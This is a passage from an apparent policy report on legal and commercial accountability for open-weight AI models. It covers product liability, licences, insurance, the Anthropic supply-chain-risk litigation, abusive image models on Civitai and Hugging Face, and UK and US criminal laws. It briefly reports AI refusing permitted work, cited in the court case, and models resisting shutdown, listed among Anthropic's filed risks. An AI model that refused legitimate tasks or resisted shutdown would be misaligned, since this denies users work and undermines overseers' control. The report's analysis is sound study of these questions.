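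A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These powers would help claimants with a developer's training records, but would not recover conversations that a user has deleted.

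The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Publishing a model for free does not by itself qualify it for the exemption, because a company that supplies software in exchange for personal data is usually acting commercially, and one that releases a model to attract customers to its cloud service may be as well. A licence that excludes some users, like Meta's for Llama, may not count as open source. It is also uncertain whether weights alone are software. The directive excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, but weights determine how a program behaves, so the directive probably covers them.

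A firm that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. If a Dutch company added a friendly interface to the hobbyist's companion model and sold subscriptions in 2027, it would be liable for a defect in the model even though it did none of the training. It could not avoid this liability through its terms of service, and its ability to pay might depend on finding an insurer. Gomes likewise identifies businesses that deploy modified models as the ones the directive binds.

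| Possible defendant in the EU | A user assembles the companion from free downloads | A firm sells it as a finished app |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Liable only if it supplied the model commercially and the defect was already there | The same, alongside the firm |
| Volunteer who fine-tuned it | Not liable | Not liable |
| Hub offering free downloads | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |
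| Maker of the app | Not liable if it is a non-commercial open-source project | Liable, including for defects in the free model |

The directive normally exempts a manufacturer from liability for defects that arose after the sale, but not when it failed to supply a safety update within its control. The publisher of an open-weight model is not responsible for users who ignore an update.

### Whether responsibility should follow control

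dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that each party should answer for the decisions it controlled. Developers control training, testing and the decision to release a model. Hubs control what they display about a model's origin and which files they check. Companies that build products control what the model can reach and when a person has to approve its actions, and users control deliberate misuse. The essay compares this with road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars that serve drunk customers all have separate duties.

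This is a fair way to assign blame, and much of the law already follows it. Conway required that the companies be able to control the risk, and the directive makes the firm that assembles a product liable for its parts. Assigning blame this way also gives developers a reason to test a companion's behaviour before release. Making them pay for whatever strangers later did to a model would discourage open release without giving them any means to prevent the harm.

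The objection is that the person in control at home is often the victim. The 15-year-old chose the model, wrote the character and ran the software, so a rule that holds whoever is in control liable would hold her liable. The hobbyist shares the blame but may be impossible to find. If Suzanne Adams's son had used a local model, her estate would be in a slightly better position than the 15-year-old, because it could claim against his estate, but only for whatever he had left.

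Product liability has never depended strictly on who controls the product. In many American states a shop must compensate a customer for a defective appliance even if it could not have discovered the fault, partly because the customer can find the shop more easily than the factory. The shop can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. This works because the shop can raise its prices to cover the risk, whereas a hobbyist who gives a model away has no sales to cover it.

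Compensation could instead come from a fund. The directive allows member states to use compensation schemes when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money. The most likely contributors would be commercial developers, who would then pay for harm from models that other people had altered.

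## Licences, indemnities, insurance and purchasing rules

Courts and regulators usually act after something has gone wrong, but a business customer can set conditions before it buys, so contracts put pressure on AI developers even when nobody sues. For example, a firm of 200 people might sell hospitals software for writing to patients and want a model to draft the letters. A few of its customers are military hospitals, so it also supplies the US government. The firm has three options.

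| | Hosted model | Open-weight model run by a cloud host | Open-weight model run by the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to cover copyright claims | Usually, with conditions | Sometimes, from the host | Rarely |
| Who maintains the output filters | The developer | The host or the firm | The firm |
| Where patients' details go | To the developer or its partner | To the host | Nowhere |
| Who can withdraw the model | The developer | The host, though the firm can move elsewhere | Nobody outside the firm |

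### Copyright indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's legal costs and damages. Microsoft began offering one to business users of its Copilot assistants in 2023, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer similar ones. If a hosted model copied a copyrighted text into a patient's letter and the author sued, the developer would pay. The law firm Reed Smith notes that these promises usually depend on the customer using the provider's content filters.

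Open-weight licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 typically disclaim all liability to users. A publisher earns nothing from a download and does not know how many people hold the model, so promising to indemnify them all would create a liability of unknown size with no income to cover it. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence instead requires users to indemnify Meta against claims arising from their own use. IBM publishes its Granite models for free but indemnifies customers who pay to use them through its own platform.

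An indemnity moves the cost of infringing output from the customer back to the developer, the company best able to prevent it. The developer's risk can be large. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has given some uncapped indemnities. These give Anthropic a good reason to stop Claude from reciting books, although the direct suits against it gave it the same reason.

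Copyright suits over training have generally targeted developers, so the missing indemnity has mattered less to users of open models than it might seem. The law firm Cooley warns in *Unlocking the Weights*, its guide for companies, that a self-hosted model may also come with no protection against inaccurate or discriminatory output. A firm that writes to patients is more likely to have a problem with a wrong dose than with copied text.

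### What insurers will cover

The firm would normally rely on its insurance to cover a claim like that. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Under the broadest, a company's general liability policy no longer covers injury, property damage or advertising claims arising from generative AI. Such an exclusion applies whichever model the firm uses.

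According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, insurers are also selling separate AI policies, much as they did with cyberattacks. Ordinary policies covered hacking at first because nobody had thought to exclude it; insurers then excluded it and sold dedicated cover. An insurer that sells AI cover can act as a kind of private inspector by asking for evidence of testing. AIUC, an American start-up, audits AI agents against its own standard and arranges cover for those that pass. A firm that uses a hosted model could show such an insurer the developer's published tests, but if it fine-tuned an open model, it would have to test the altered version itself.

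The comparison with cyber insurance works for wrong letters, which are frequent and cheap enough for insurers to learn from, but not for catastrophes. Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole industry. Sellers reports that insurers did not pay all of Anthropic's $1.5 billion book settlement. Uninsured losses give a developer more reason to be careful, but it can lose no more than its assets, even if a disaster causes more damage than that.

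### Records that customers ask for

Hospitals may demand the right to audit a supplier, and the EU's voluntary model clauses for public bodies buying AI include such a right. The supplier then has to pass the demand on to the model's developer. A developer that hosts its own model can usually supply security reports, but seldom an account of its training data. If the model is open-weight, the supplier can prove exactly which file it runs and test it as often as the hospital likes.

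The firm may lack the file's history. Cooley advises companies to check the provenance and licensing of any model they obtain through an intermediary or in modified form. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, notes that only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training datasets in the field provided for it. It recommends a machine-readable list of each model's components. A hospital's demand gives the firm a reason to prefer models with such a list, and gives developers who want business customers a reason to write one.

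### Licences as a lever on users

A licence is the developer's own attempt to control what happens after a download. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than that people keep the notices when they pass the model on. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a developer cannot coherently combine Apache 2.0 with a list of forbidden uses, because the licence grants rights unconditionally and its conditions for redistribution are complete.

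Meta's Llama licence restricts very large companies and includes an acceptable-use policy that forbids, among other things, military use and help with weapons. Open Responsible AI Licences, or OpenRAIL, let anyone use a model except for listed purposes, and require anyone who redistributes it to apply the same restrictions. In September 2022 these licences covered 0.54% of model repositories on Hugging Face, according to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023).

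Hugging Face has enforced at least one such restriction. Its staff took down a model fine-tuned to sing in the voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping, citing a custom licence on one of the components that forbade political use. A takedown is quicker than a lawsuit and needs no proof of damage, but it removes only Hugging Face's copy.

### Whether restrictions survive copying

A restriction works only if it is passed on with the model. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models up to April 2025. They searched GitHub, the main site for sharing software, for Python programs that used any of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. After discarding programs that mentioned a model without running it, they had 136,375 projects using 6,999 models.

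The study compared the licence at each step. By its count, 35.5% of the links between a model and a project (128,568 of 362,424) broke the model's terms. When a model had an AI-specific licence, which usually restricts how the model can be used, only 0.4% of the projects kept a licence of that kind. Projects kept non-commercial terms in 6.7% of cases, and copyleft terms, which require people to share their own versions on the same conditions, in 25.3%. Most of the rest switched to permissive licences. *Don't Trust the Label* later found that 4.2% kept AI-specific licences, which is still very low.

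The 35.5% depends on how one reads those licences. Two older sets of compatibility rules, which take little account of clauses about use, produced rates of 3.2% and 1.1% on the same links. Jewitt and colleagues' own figure falls to about 5% without the violations that involve AI-specific licences. They count a project as non-compliant if it lacks the model's original terms, even though its own code may carry another licence. But many programs contain no weights and fetch the model from Hugging Face when they start. Their developers have arguably redistributed nothing, and the hub still displays the original licence. The result is therefore stronger evidence that people who use these programs seldom see the restrictions than that developers are breaking the law.

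Licence terms also tend to get lost when one model is built from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that licences in model families tend to drift towards permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and bans sexually explicit content. If a hobbyist publishes a Gemma derivative labelled MIT, our firm may adopt it in good faith without knowing of either condition. The hobbyist cannot grant rights that Google withheld, but Google would have to notice and object to enforce its terms.

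Jewitt and colleagues' software could suggest a compliant licence for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects, so many of the conflicts may come from carelessness. Better labels could fix those, but would not stop people who know the terms and ignore them.

### Whether anyone owns the weights

In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta called this use unauthorised. Özcan and colleagues use the case as their example when they argue that licences are hard to enforce. A few days after the report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, making an exception to its ban on military use.

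Even if Meta could reach a defendant, it might struggle to enforce its licence. A copyright licence permits something that would otherwise infringe, so it depends on there being a copyright. Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that model weights are largely not copyrightable, because they are functional numbers produced by an automated process and American copyright protects human expression. If they are right, a model could infringe a songwriter's copyright, as the Munich court held that Suno's did, even though its developer owned no copyright in the model.

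The developer could sue for breach of contract instead. But a contract binds only people who agreed to it, and someone who received the file from a friend may never have agreed. US copyright law also overrides some state-law claims that would recreate copyright by contract, and courts disagree about how many. Henderson and Lemley report that developers had suspended accounts for breaking their terms but that none had sought damages or a court order. Suspension works on a hosted model because the user needs the account to keep using it.

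Lawmakers have nonetheless relied on licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to make their licensees keep the feature that marks content as AI-generated, and to revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that someone has disabled it. A licensee who has the weights can still run the model after the licence is revoked. Henderson and Lemley would prefer statutes that ban harmful uses directly, since private terms can also stifle research and competition. An advantage of their proposal is that a legislature, rather than a developer such as Meta, would decide what counts as misuse, though the police would still have to find the user.

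### The government as a customer

Governments buy enough to demand evidence that a product is safe. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the US Defense Department cleared it to support classified work. A cloud service must also pass a federal security review before agencies entrust it with sensitive data. Whoever hosts an open-weight model must meet these requirements. The checks concern the security of the supplier and its computers more than the model's behaviour. A 2025 White House memorandum did address behaviour by requiring agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to assess the consequences, but it exempted national security systems.

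The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, has also used its purchasing power to remove limits on AI use. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI made possible. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" clause.

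On 27 February President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March his department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a status meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. It did so under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation under each one in a different court.

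Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August under one of them. She found that the designation was baseless and that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude under a law for products essential to national defence. The day after the designation became final, one of his deputies wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government conceded that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was running on military systems.

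On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one. This law does not require malice, so a reasonable fear that Claude might refuse a task during an operation was enough (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). The court cited an earlier incident in which Claude declined to answer questions from researchers at a federal agency. Lin had treated the incident as a problem with the ordinary commercial version that had already been solved. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

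AFPI, a think tank that backed the government in the appeal, argues that a supplier cannot keep a "private veto over lawful operations". Lin agreed that the department may choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help it move to one. The harder issue is whether the government may also shut a company out of other firms' defence work. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which seventeen former officials warn that shutting companies out in this way will discourage developers from setting safeguards at all. Anthropic told the court that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. It has so far kept its two limits, but a smaller company might not have been able to.

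Under the appeal ruling, our firm has to keep Claude out of what it delivers to military hospitals. The federal order against DeepSeek, described earlier, rules out some open-weight alternatives for civilian agencies. Buyers that object to suppliers' limits still have a reason to favour open weights, because a permissive licence sets no such limits and the publisher cannot switch the model off. A defence ministry would value the same freedom that defeats Meta's ban on military use.

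### What investors learn

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must describe the main risks to the business in a registration document. If that document contains a serious misstatement or omission, people who bought the shares can sue, and the company can be liable even if the error was innocent. Anthropic filed its document on 26 October 2026, before listing on 19 November. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, nearly a third of its 335 pages concerned risks, including cyberattacks, weapons development, and models that resist being shut down. Sellers adds that the filing revealed that the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information.

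Disclosure gives outsiders facts that Anthropic might otherwise have kept private, such as the state of its insurance. It does not oblige the company to reduce the risks it discloses, and a clear warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that the company misled them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the filing plays down the danger and treats keeping models under control as an ordinary business matter.

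Shareholders also have little power to demand more spending on safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust with no financial stake generally chooses most of the board. This protects the company from investors who want less spending on safety, too. Some publishers of open-weight models, including Meta and Alibaba, are also publicly traded. Their disclosures cover risks to the company's finances, so harm done with someone else's copy of a model is relevant only if it might cost the publisher money.

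### Someone with no contract to lose

Suppose one of the firm's programmers downloads the same open-weight model at home. No hospital audits her, no insurer asks how she tested it, and she has no investors. She would have little use for a copyright indemnity, because nobody is likely to sue over letters she never sends. Her home insurance may one day exclude AI claims, but that will not change her behaviour if she never expected to make one.

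Of these constraints, only the licence applies to someone who downloads an open-weight model, and on paper it goes further than any regulator can. If a user breaks Llama's terms, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model. But Meta is unlikely to find out, and it might have no right that a court would enforce. Under a permissive licence, a developer can enforce only the requirement to keep the notices.

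If she fine-tunes the model and wants her employer to use it, however, the firm's lawyers will ask which licence the original carried and what data she added. Its insurer may want test results, and a military hospital may refuse the model because of where it came from. She can avoid these checks by keeping the model for her own use.

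## Stable Diffusion, Civitai and the laws against abusive image models

Criminal law can apply to a private person who has signed no contract and has no assets worth suing for. Lawmakers have begun to use it against people who make or keep abusive image models. Many of these models derive from Stable Diffusion, the open-weight family at issue in Getty's claim against Stability AI. Many people use Stable Diffusion for ordinary art and design, but some use it to make sexual images of children, or of real adults who did not consent.

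### Abuse images in the training data

Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a dataset that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. The dataset lists the web addresses and captions of about 5.8 billion images, which developers download separately.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, a study of the dataset by the observatory's chief technologist (Thiel, 2023). Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known child abuse images, and used software to look for similar ones. He found hundreds of known abuse images, along with new ones that outside organisations confirmed. According to LAION (2024), the study identified 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse images, about one in every 5.8 million links in the dataset.

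LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. It then obtained more than 16 million fingerprints from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. On 30 August 2024 it released a cleaned version with 5.5 billion links. LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit and thinks more than half of those links were already dead. But the limit applies only to images the two organisations already knew about, so LAION also removed millions of entries its filters had marked as suspicious.

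People with the old list can compare it with the new one and delete anything the new one leaves out, but nobody can make them do so. The comparison does not reveal which links are illegal, because the lists differ by tens of millions of links, most of them harmless. Thiel told 404 Media, a technology news site, that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid them.

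The clean-up did not change models already trained on the old dataset. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford group thought the abuse images probably made AI tools better at producing harmful pictures, despite their tiny share of the data. The child-protection group Thorn, in a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), calls Stable Diffusion 1.5 a uniquely high risk. It blames both the abuse images in the training data and the combination of sexual images of adults with innocent images of children. So removing 2,236 links would probably not have made the model safe.

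### One page removed, many copies left

Stanford recommended that model hubs stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked proper safeguards. Runway, which had published version 1.5 in 2022, removed it from Hugging Face in late August 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). Runway called this a planned retirement of old research models, so Stanford's advice may not have been the reason.

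A community account soon re-uploaded the same model to Hugging Face. The account's *SD v1.5* page showed 2.36 million recent downloads in November 2025, though automated downloads inflate such counts. Another user's re-upload, labelled as an archive, was still available in July 2026. Hugging Face could delete both pages, but not the copies people already have.

The model also remains in use through models derived from it. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of the anonymous forum 4chan, found that people who make fake nude images there rely mainly on two open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Alibaba's Wan video models. It recommends that, before releasing a model, developers test how easily others could adapt it for abuse. Such tests can improve future models but not version 1.5, which has already been released.

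### Civitai and its card processor

Civitai, an American hub for image models founded in 2022, had about 3 million registered users by late 2024. Users upload modified versions of models, share pictures and pay one another in a virtual currency called Buzz. For years, the site's rules prohibited suggestive pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them, as long as the models' sample images were not suggestive.

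Payment companies had more influence on these rules than users' complaints did. A hub can host files without card payments, but it needs revenue for storage and staff. On 23 April 2025 Civitai banned depictions of incest and self-harm, and stopped users from earning money on content showing real people. It made the changes under pressure from payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

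Civitai's changes did not satisfy its payment processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that from 23 May users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card. That month Civitai also banned models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited both the payment companies and new laws in the US and Europe as reasons for the ban. The timing and the company's explanation are good evidence that this pressure changed its rules, but they do not show how much was due to the payment companies and how much to the laws.

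Civitai continued to host explicit content after card companies stopped handling its payments. It accepted cryptocurrency and, according to an October 2025 announcement attributed to Civitai (2025), offered card payments on a separate site for non-explicit material while keeping the rest on the original site.

Payment companies are also poor judges of what should be online. They have often refused lawful adult businesses, and they answer to no court for these decisions, whereas a law that prohibits particular conduct at least gives the accused a hearing. In an earlier 404 Media article, Mike Stabile of the Free Speech Coalition, which represents the adult industry, complained that Stripe barred sex workers while profiting from AI platforms that exploited their images.

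### Counting the models and the requests

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted models of real people on Civitai before the ban. It found 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", which together had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. One user had uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the uploaders had shared only one. Some models depicted little-known people, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

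The study also examined 15,349 derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux, another open-weight image family, on Civitai and Hugging Face. It found 2,083 models of identifiable people, 96% of them women. The researchers judged the models from their names and descriptions and generated no images, so their count is solid evidence of how many such models were available, but not of how many people used them to make sexual images.

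Demand is easier to see in Civitai's bounties, a feature that lets users offer Buzz for a model or picture they want. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examines 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 requested depictions of real people, and 289 of those were for women. Only 24 of the 323 were sexually explicit as written, though a requester may want sexual content without saying so. Explicit bounties of all kinds paid about $6 on average, so money was probably not the main motive for most people who answered them.

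Civitai enforced its rules unevenly. It was supposed to mark requests for a real person's likeness with a notice about what was allowed, but the notice was missing from 14% of the non-explicit requests and 42% of the explicit ones. It banned all requests for real people's likenesses in August 2024, yet some remained on the site when the study was written. Civitai did better with plainly illegal material. It told Thorn that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models intended for child abuse images, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic children.

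Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight hubs for image models that uploaders advertised for purposes the hubs' own rules prohibit or restrict, and found 23,947 by May 2026. An AI classifier sorted them, and matched human judgement in 90% of a sample of 500. The total counts copies and versions separately and includes much that is lawful in many countries, such as adult pornography and pictures of cartoon characters. Of the entries, 935 advertised the likeness of a real person, and 1,105 were classed as sexual content involving minors, a category not limited to photorealistic pictures.

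### Whether the bans reduced the abuse

On 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules, a large batch of its models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. Wang and colleagues report that about 12% of the models they found were still reachable after their original hub had banned them. The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

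Similarly, users downloaded models of real people before the ban on them took effect and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about one for every seven that Hawkins and colleagues had counted on Civitai. The ban would have put most of the models out of easy reach if Hugging Face had been the only other place to find them, but nobody has counted the copies in private collections or on smaller sites.

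Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archive's model files to 942 Hugging Face repositories belonging to only 424 accounts, so Hugging Face alone could remove a large part of the archive. Searching names and descriptions would not be enough to find the files, because 80% of those repositories had no description or an empty one.

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined deepfake pictures rather than the models that make them. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, a federal law against publishing intimate images without consent, on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for deepfake pornography, closed after losing a service provider. The study tracked three other forums until September. It compared each forum's deepfake section with the same forum's ordinary pornographic sections, weighted to match the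 deepfake section's activity before April.

Deepfake activity rose above the comparison on all three forums. One forum gained about 737 extra posts a week, another gained about 103 in its AI category, and the request board on 4chan gained about 3,300. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86% asked for fake sexual images of someone, usually a private person such as a classmate or colleague. MrDeepfakes had averaged only about 130 posts a week over its lifetime, so its former users alone probably do not explain the growth.

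These results are strong evidence that passing the law and losing one big site did not suppress the activity, but weaker evidence that either event caused the rise. Growth on the first forum began in March, before both events, and better tools may have increased demand everywhere. The study ended eight months before platforms had to comply with the Act's removal rules, so it cannot show whether those rules work.

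### Grok and a single operator

Regulators could act more easily against a hosted system. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to make them appear nearly undressed. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Two days later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

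Journalists still obtained some sexualised images from Grok after the change. But regulators could take their concerns to X, which could alter the system for every user at once. No one had that control over Stable Diffusion 1.5, and people were still downloading it more than two years after Stanford issued its advice about the model.

Parliament also responded to the episode with the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April. According to UKTN (2026), the Act requires chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content. Platforms must remove an intimate image and any copies within 48 hours of a valid report. When someone makes such an image at home with an open-weight model, there is no operator with such a duty.

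### What the criminal laws prohibit

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* contains two offences covering image-making tools, one for tools that make child abuse images and one for tools that make fake intimate images of people who have not consented. The American Take It Down Act covers publishing the images.

| | UK: child abuse image-generators | UK: nudification tools | US: Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
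| Prohibited acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering the tool | Making, adapting, supplying or offering the tool | Publishing an intimate image without consent, or threatening to, including AI-made images |
| What prosecutors must prove | Someone made or adapted the tool for creating child abuse images, or for helping to create them | A reasonable person would consider that the defendant made or supplied the tool for creating fake intimate images | The defendant knowingly published the image; for an AI-made image of an adult, also that there was no consent and that the defendant intended or caused harm |
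| Main defence | The defendant did not know what the tool was and had no cause to suspect it (possession and supply only) | The defendant took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent | The image concerns a matter of public interest, among other exceptions |
| Maximum prison term | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years for images of adults, 3 for images of children |
| Does it cover keeping a model at home? | Yes | No | No |

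The British offences define a "thing" to include programs, electronic information and services, so a weights file qualifies. Model hubs have a defence if they did not know what a user had uploaded and removed it promptly once they knew. A company's directors can also be guilty if they consented to the offence. British courts can try UK nationals for some acts abroad.

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or supply a nudification tool from 29 June 2026. This covers someone who adapts a model for nudification at home, even if they never share it. Only downloading and keeping such a tool is not an offence under this section, but using it to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent is a separate crime.

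Section 72 of the Act, which creates the child abuse offence, was not yet in force on 28 July 2026 and had no start date, although the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026) gives 29 June as the start date for the Act as a whole.

Under the Take It Down Act, platforms that host users' content must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This duty began on 19 May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The Act covers visual depictions, and a weights file is not one, so a model hub would have to remove an offending sample picture but not the model that made it.

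### Prosecutions so far

British prosecutors brought cases before these laws, because child abuse images are illegal in Britain however they are made. In October 2024 a court in Bolton sentenced a man to 18 years for offences that included using AI software to turn photographs of real children into abuse images. In April 2026 US federal prosecutors announced what they believed was the first conviction under the Take It Down Act, after an Ohio man pleaded guilty to publishing AI-made images, among other crimes.

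In another American case, prosecutors charged a Wisconsin man in May 2024 with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of children that he had allegedly made with Stable Diffusion. Investigators learned of him because Instagram reported his account. In February 2025 the judge dismissed the possession charge, because a 1969 Supreme Court ruling protects the private possession of obscene material at home, but let the other charges continue. The government appealed. An American law against merely possessing a model for making such images would probably meet the same objection.

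### Why a possession offence reaches held copies

A possession offence requires only that a person has the file, whereas civil measures need a customer, a service or someone who can pay. Police can seize the computer holding the file. The offence also covers copies downloaded before the hub deleted the model's page, which matters because many banned models remain in circulation.

The law also helps where a seller keeps no generated images and so could escape the older image offences. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes offenders who adapt ordinary models using abuse images, or pictures of a particular child, and sell the adapted models for profit. A buyer could then produce new images of a real victim at any time. The Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to models of 128 named victims.

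But the possession offence is narrow. According to the factsheet, it targets people who optimise models for abuse, not AI developers. Stable Diffusion 1.5 can produce illegal pictures, but its makers did not build it for that purpose, so someone who merely keeps the base model is probably not committing the offence. The offence therefore does not achieve the withdrawal of the model that Stanford wanted.

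### The objections

Finding offenders is hard. The factsheet cites an estimate that up to 840,000 people in Britain have a sexual interest in children, and the authorities have identified only a minority. When someone runs a model offline, there are no messages for a platform to report. The Act lets border officers make a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it holds abuse images. They then scan it only for known images, so the scan would lead them to a model only if the traveller also had such images. Police will probably find most illegal models while investigating something else. That limits the offence as a deterrent, though it still gives police a further charge against people they catch.

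The definitions may also be too broad. A tool can count if it helps someone create illegal images, and many models have several purposes. Models with an explicit name or seller's description will be easy cases. A merged model that its maker intended for lawful adult pictures is harder, because the file does not show why anyone made it. The holder has to prove that they did not know and had no cause for suspicion, which could be difficult for someone who downloaded a large collection without looking through it. Prosecutors can limit this risk by charging only where messages, images or payments show the purpose, but the Act does not require them to.

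For nudification tools, the defence of taking all reasonable steps raises a different problem for open releases. A hosted service can refuse requests and check photographs, but a publisher of weights has to take precautions before release, for example by excluding sexual images from the training data. A court may have to decide whether that is enough when others can retrain the model. The section is unlikely to cover a general image model that nobody promotes for nudification, because the test is what a reasonable person would think the model was for.

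The laws conflict most directly with the work of researchers who test models. Hawkins and colleagues avoided this conflict by studying only models' names and descriptions, which cannot show what a model can do. Anyone in Britain who obtains a model adapted for child abuse images, even to test it, will commit the offence unless a defence applies. One defence covers acts done to prevent or investigate crime, and others protect Ofcom and the intelligence services. Ministers can also authorise organisations to hold such models for testing. A charity or large developer may get that permission, but an independent researcher without it would have to rely on the crime-prevention defence and prove it in court.

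## Kimi K3 and the US proposals to restrict Chinese open-weight models

In the summer of 2026 the US government considered restricting general-purpose models from China, which anyone may lawfully own and most people use for ordinary work. This is a much broader group than the models Britain's possession offence targets, which are image models that someone adapted for a crime. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, prompted the US proposals.

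According to Interconnected, a blog on technology and policy, Moonshot published the weights of its later Kimi models because the first, which was closed, attracted so little interest. Moonshot launched K3 on its own service on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot AI reported in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beat the other models tested. So many people signed up that Moonshot ran short of computing power and temporarily stopped accepting new users.

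Moonshot attached a new condition to the weights, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes it in full. A business that sells access to models, and whose corporate group earned more than $20 million over 12 months, must sign an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Other users need no such agreement. On the day Moonshot published the weights, seven hosts were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Outlook Business reports that Moonshot had revenue-sharing agreements with smaller cloud platforms and was seeking them with large American ones.

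### The accusation of distillation

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, wrote on X that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. A developer distills a strong model by sending it many questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. Kratsios called ordinary distillation useful but objected to covert copying on an industrial scale. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built a platform for switching between several routes to American models to avoid detection. He also alleged that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used more of them in Thailand.

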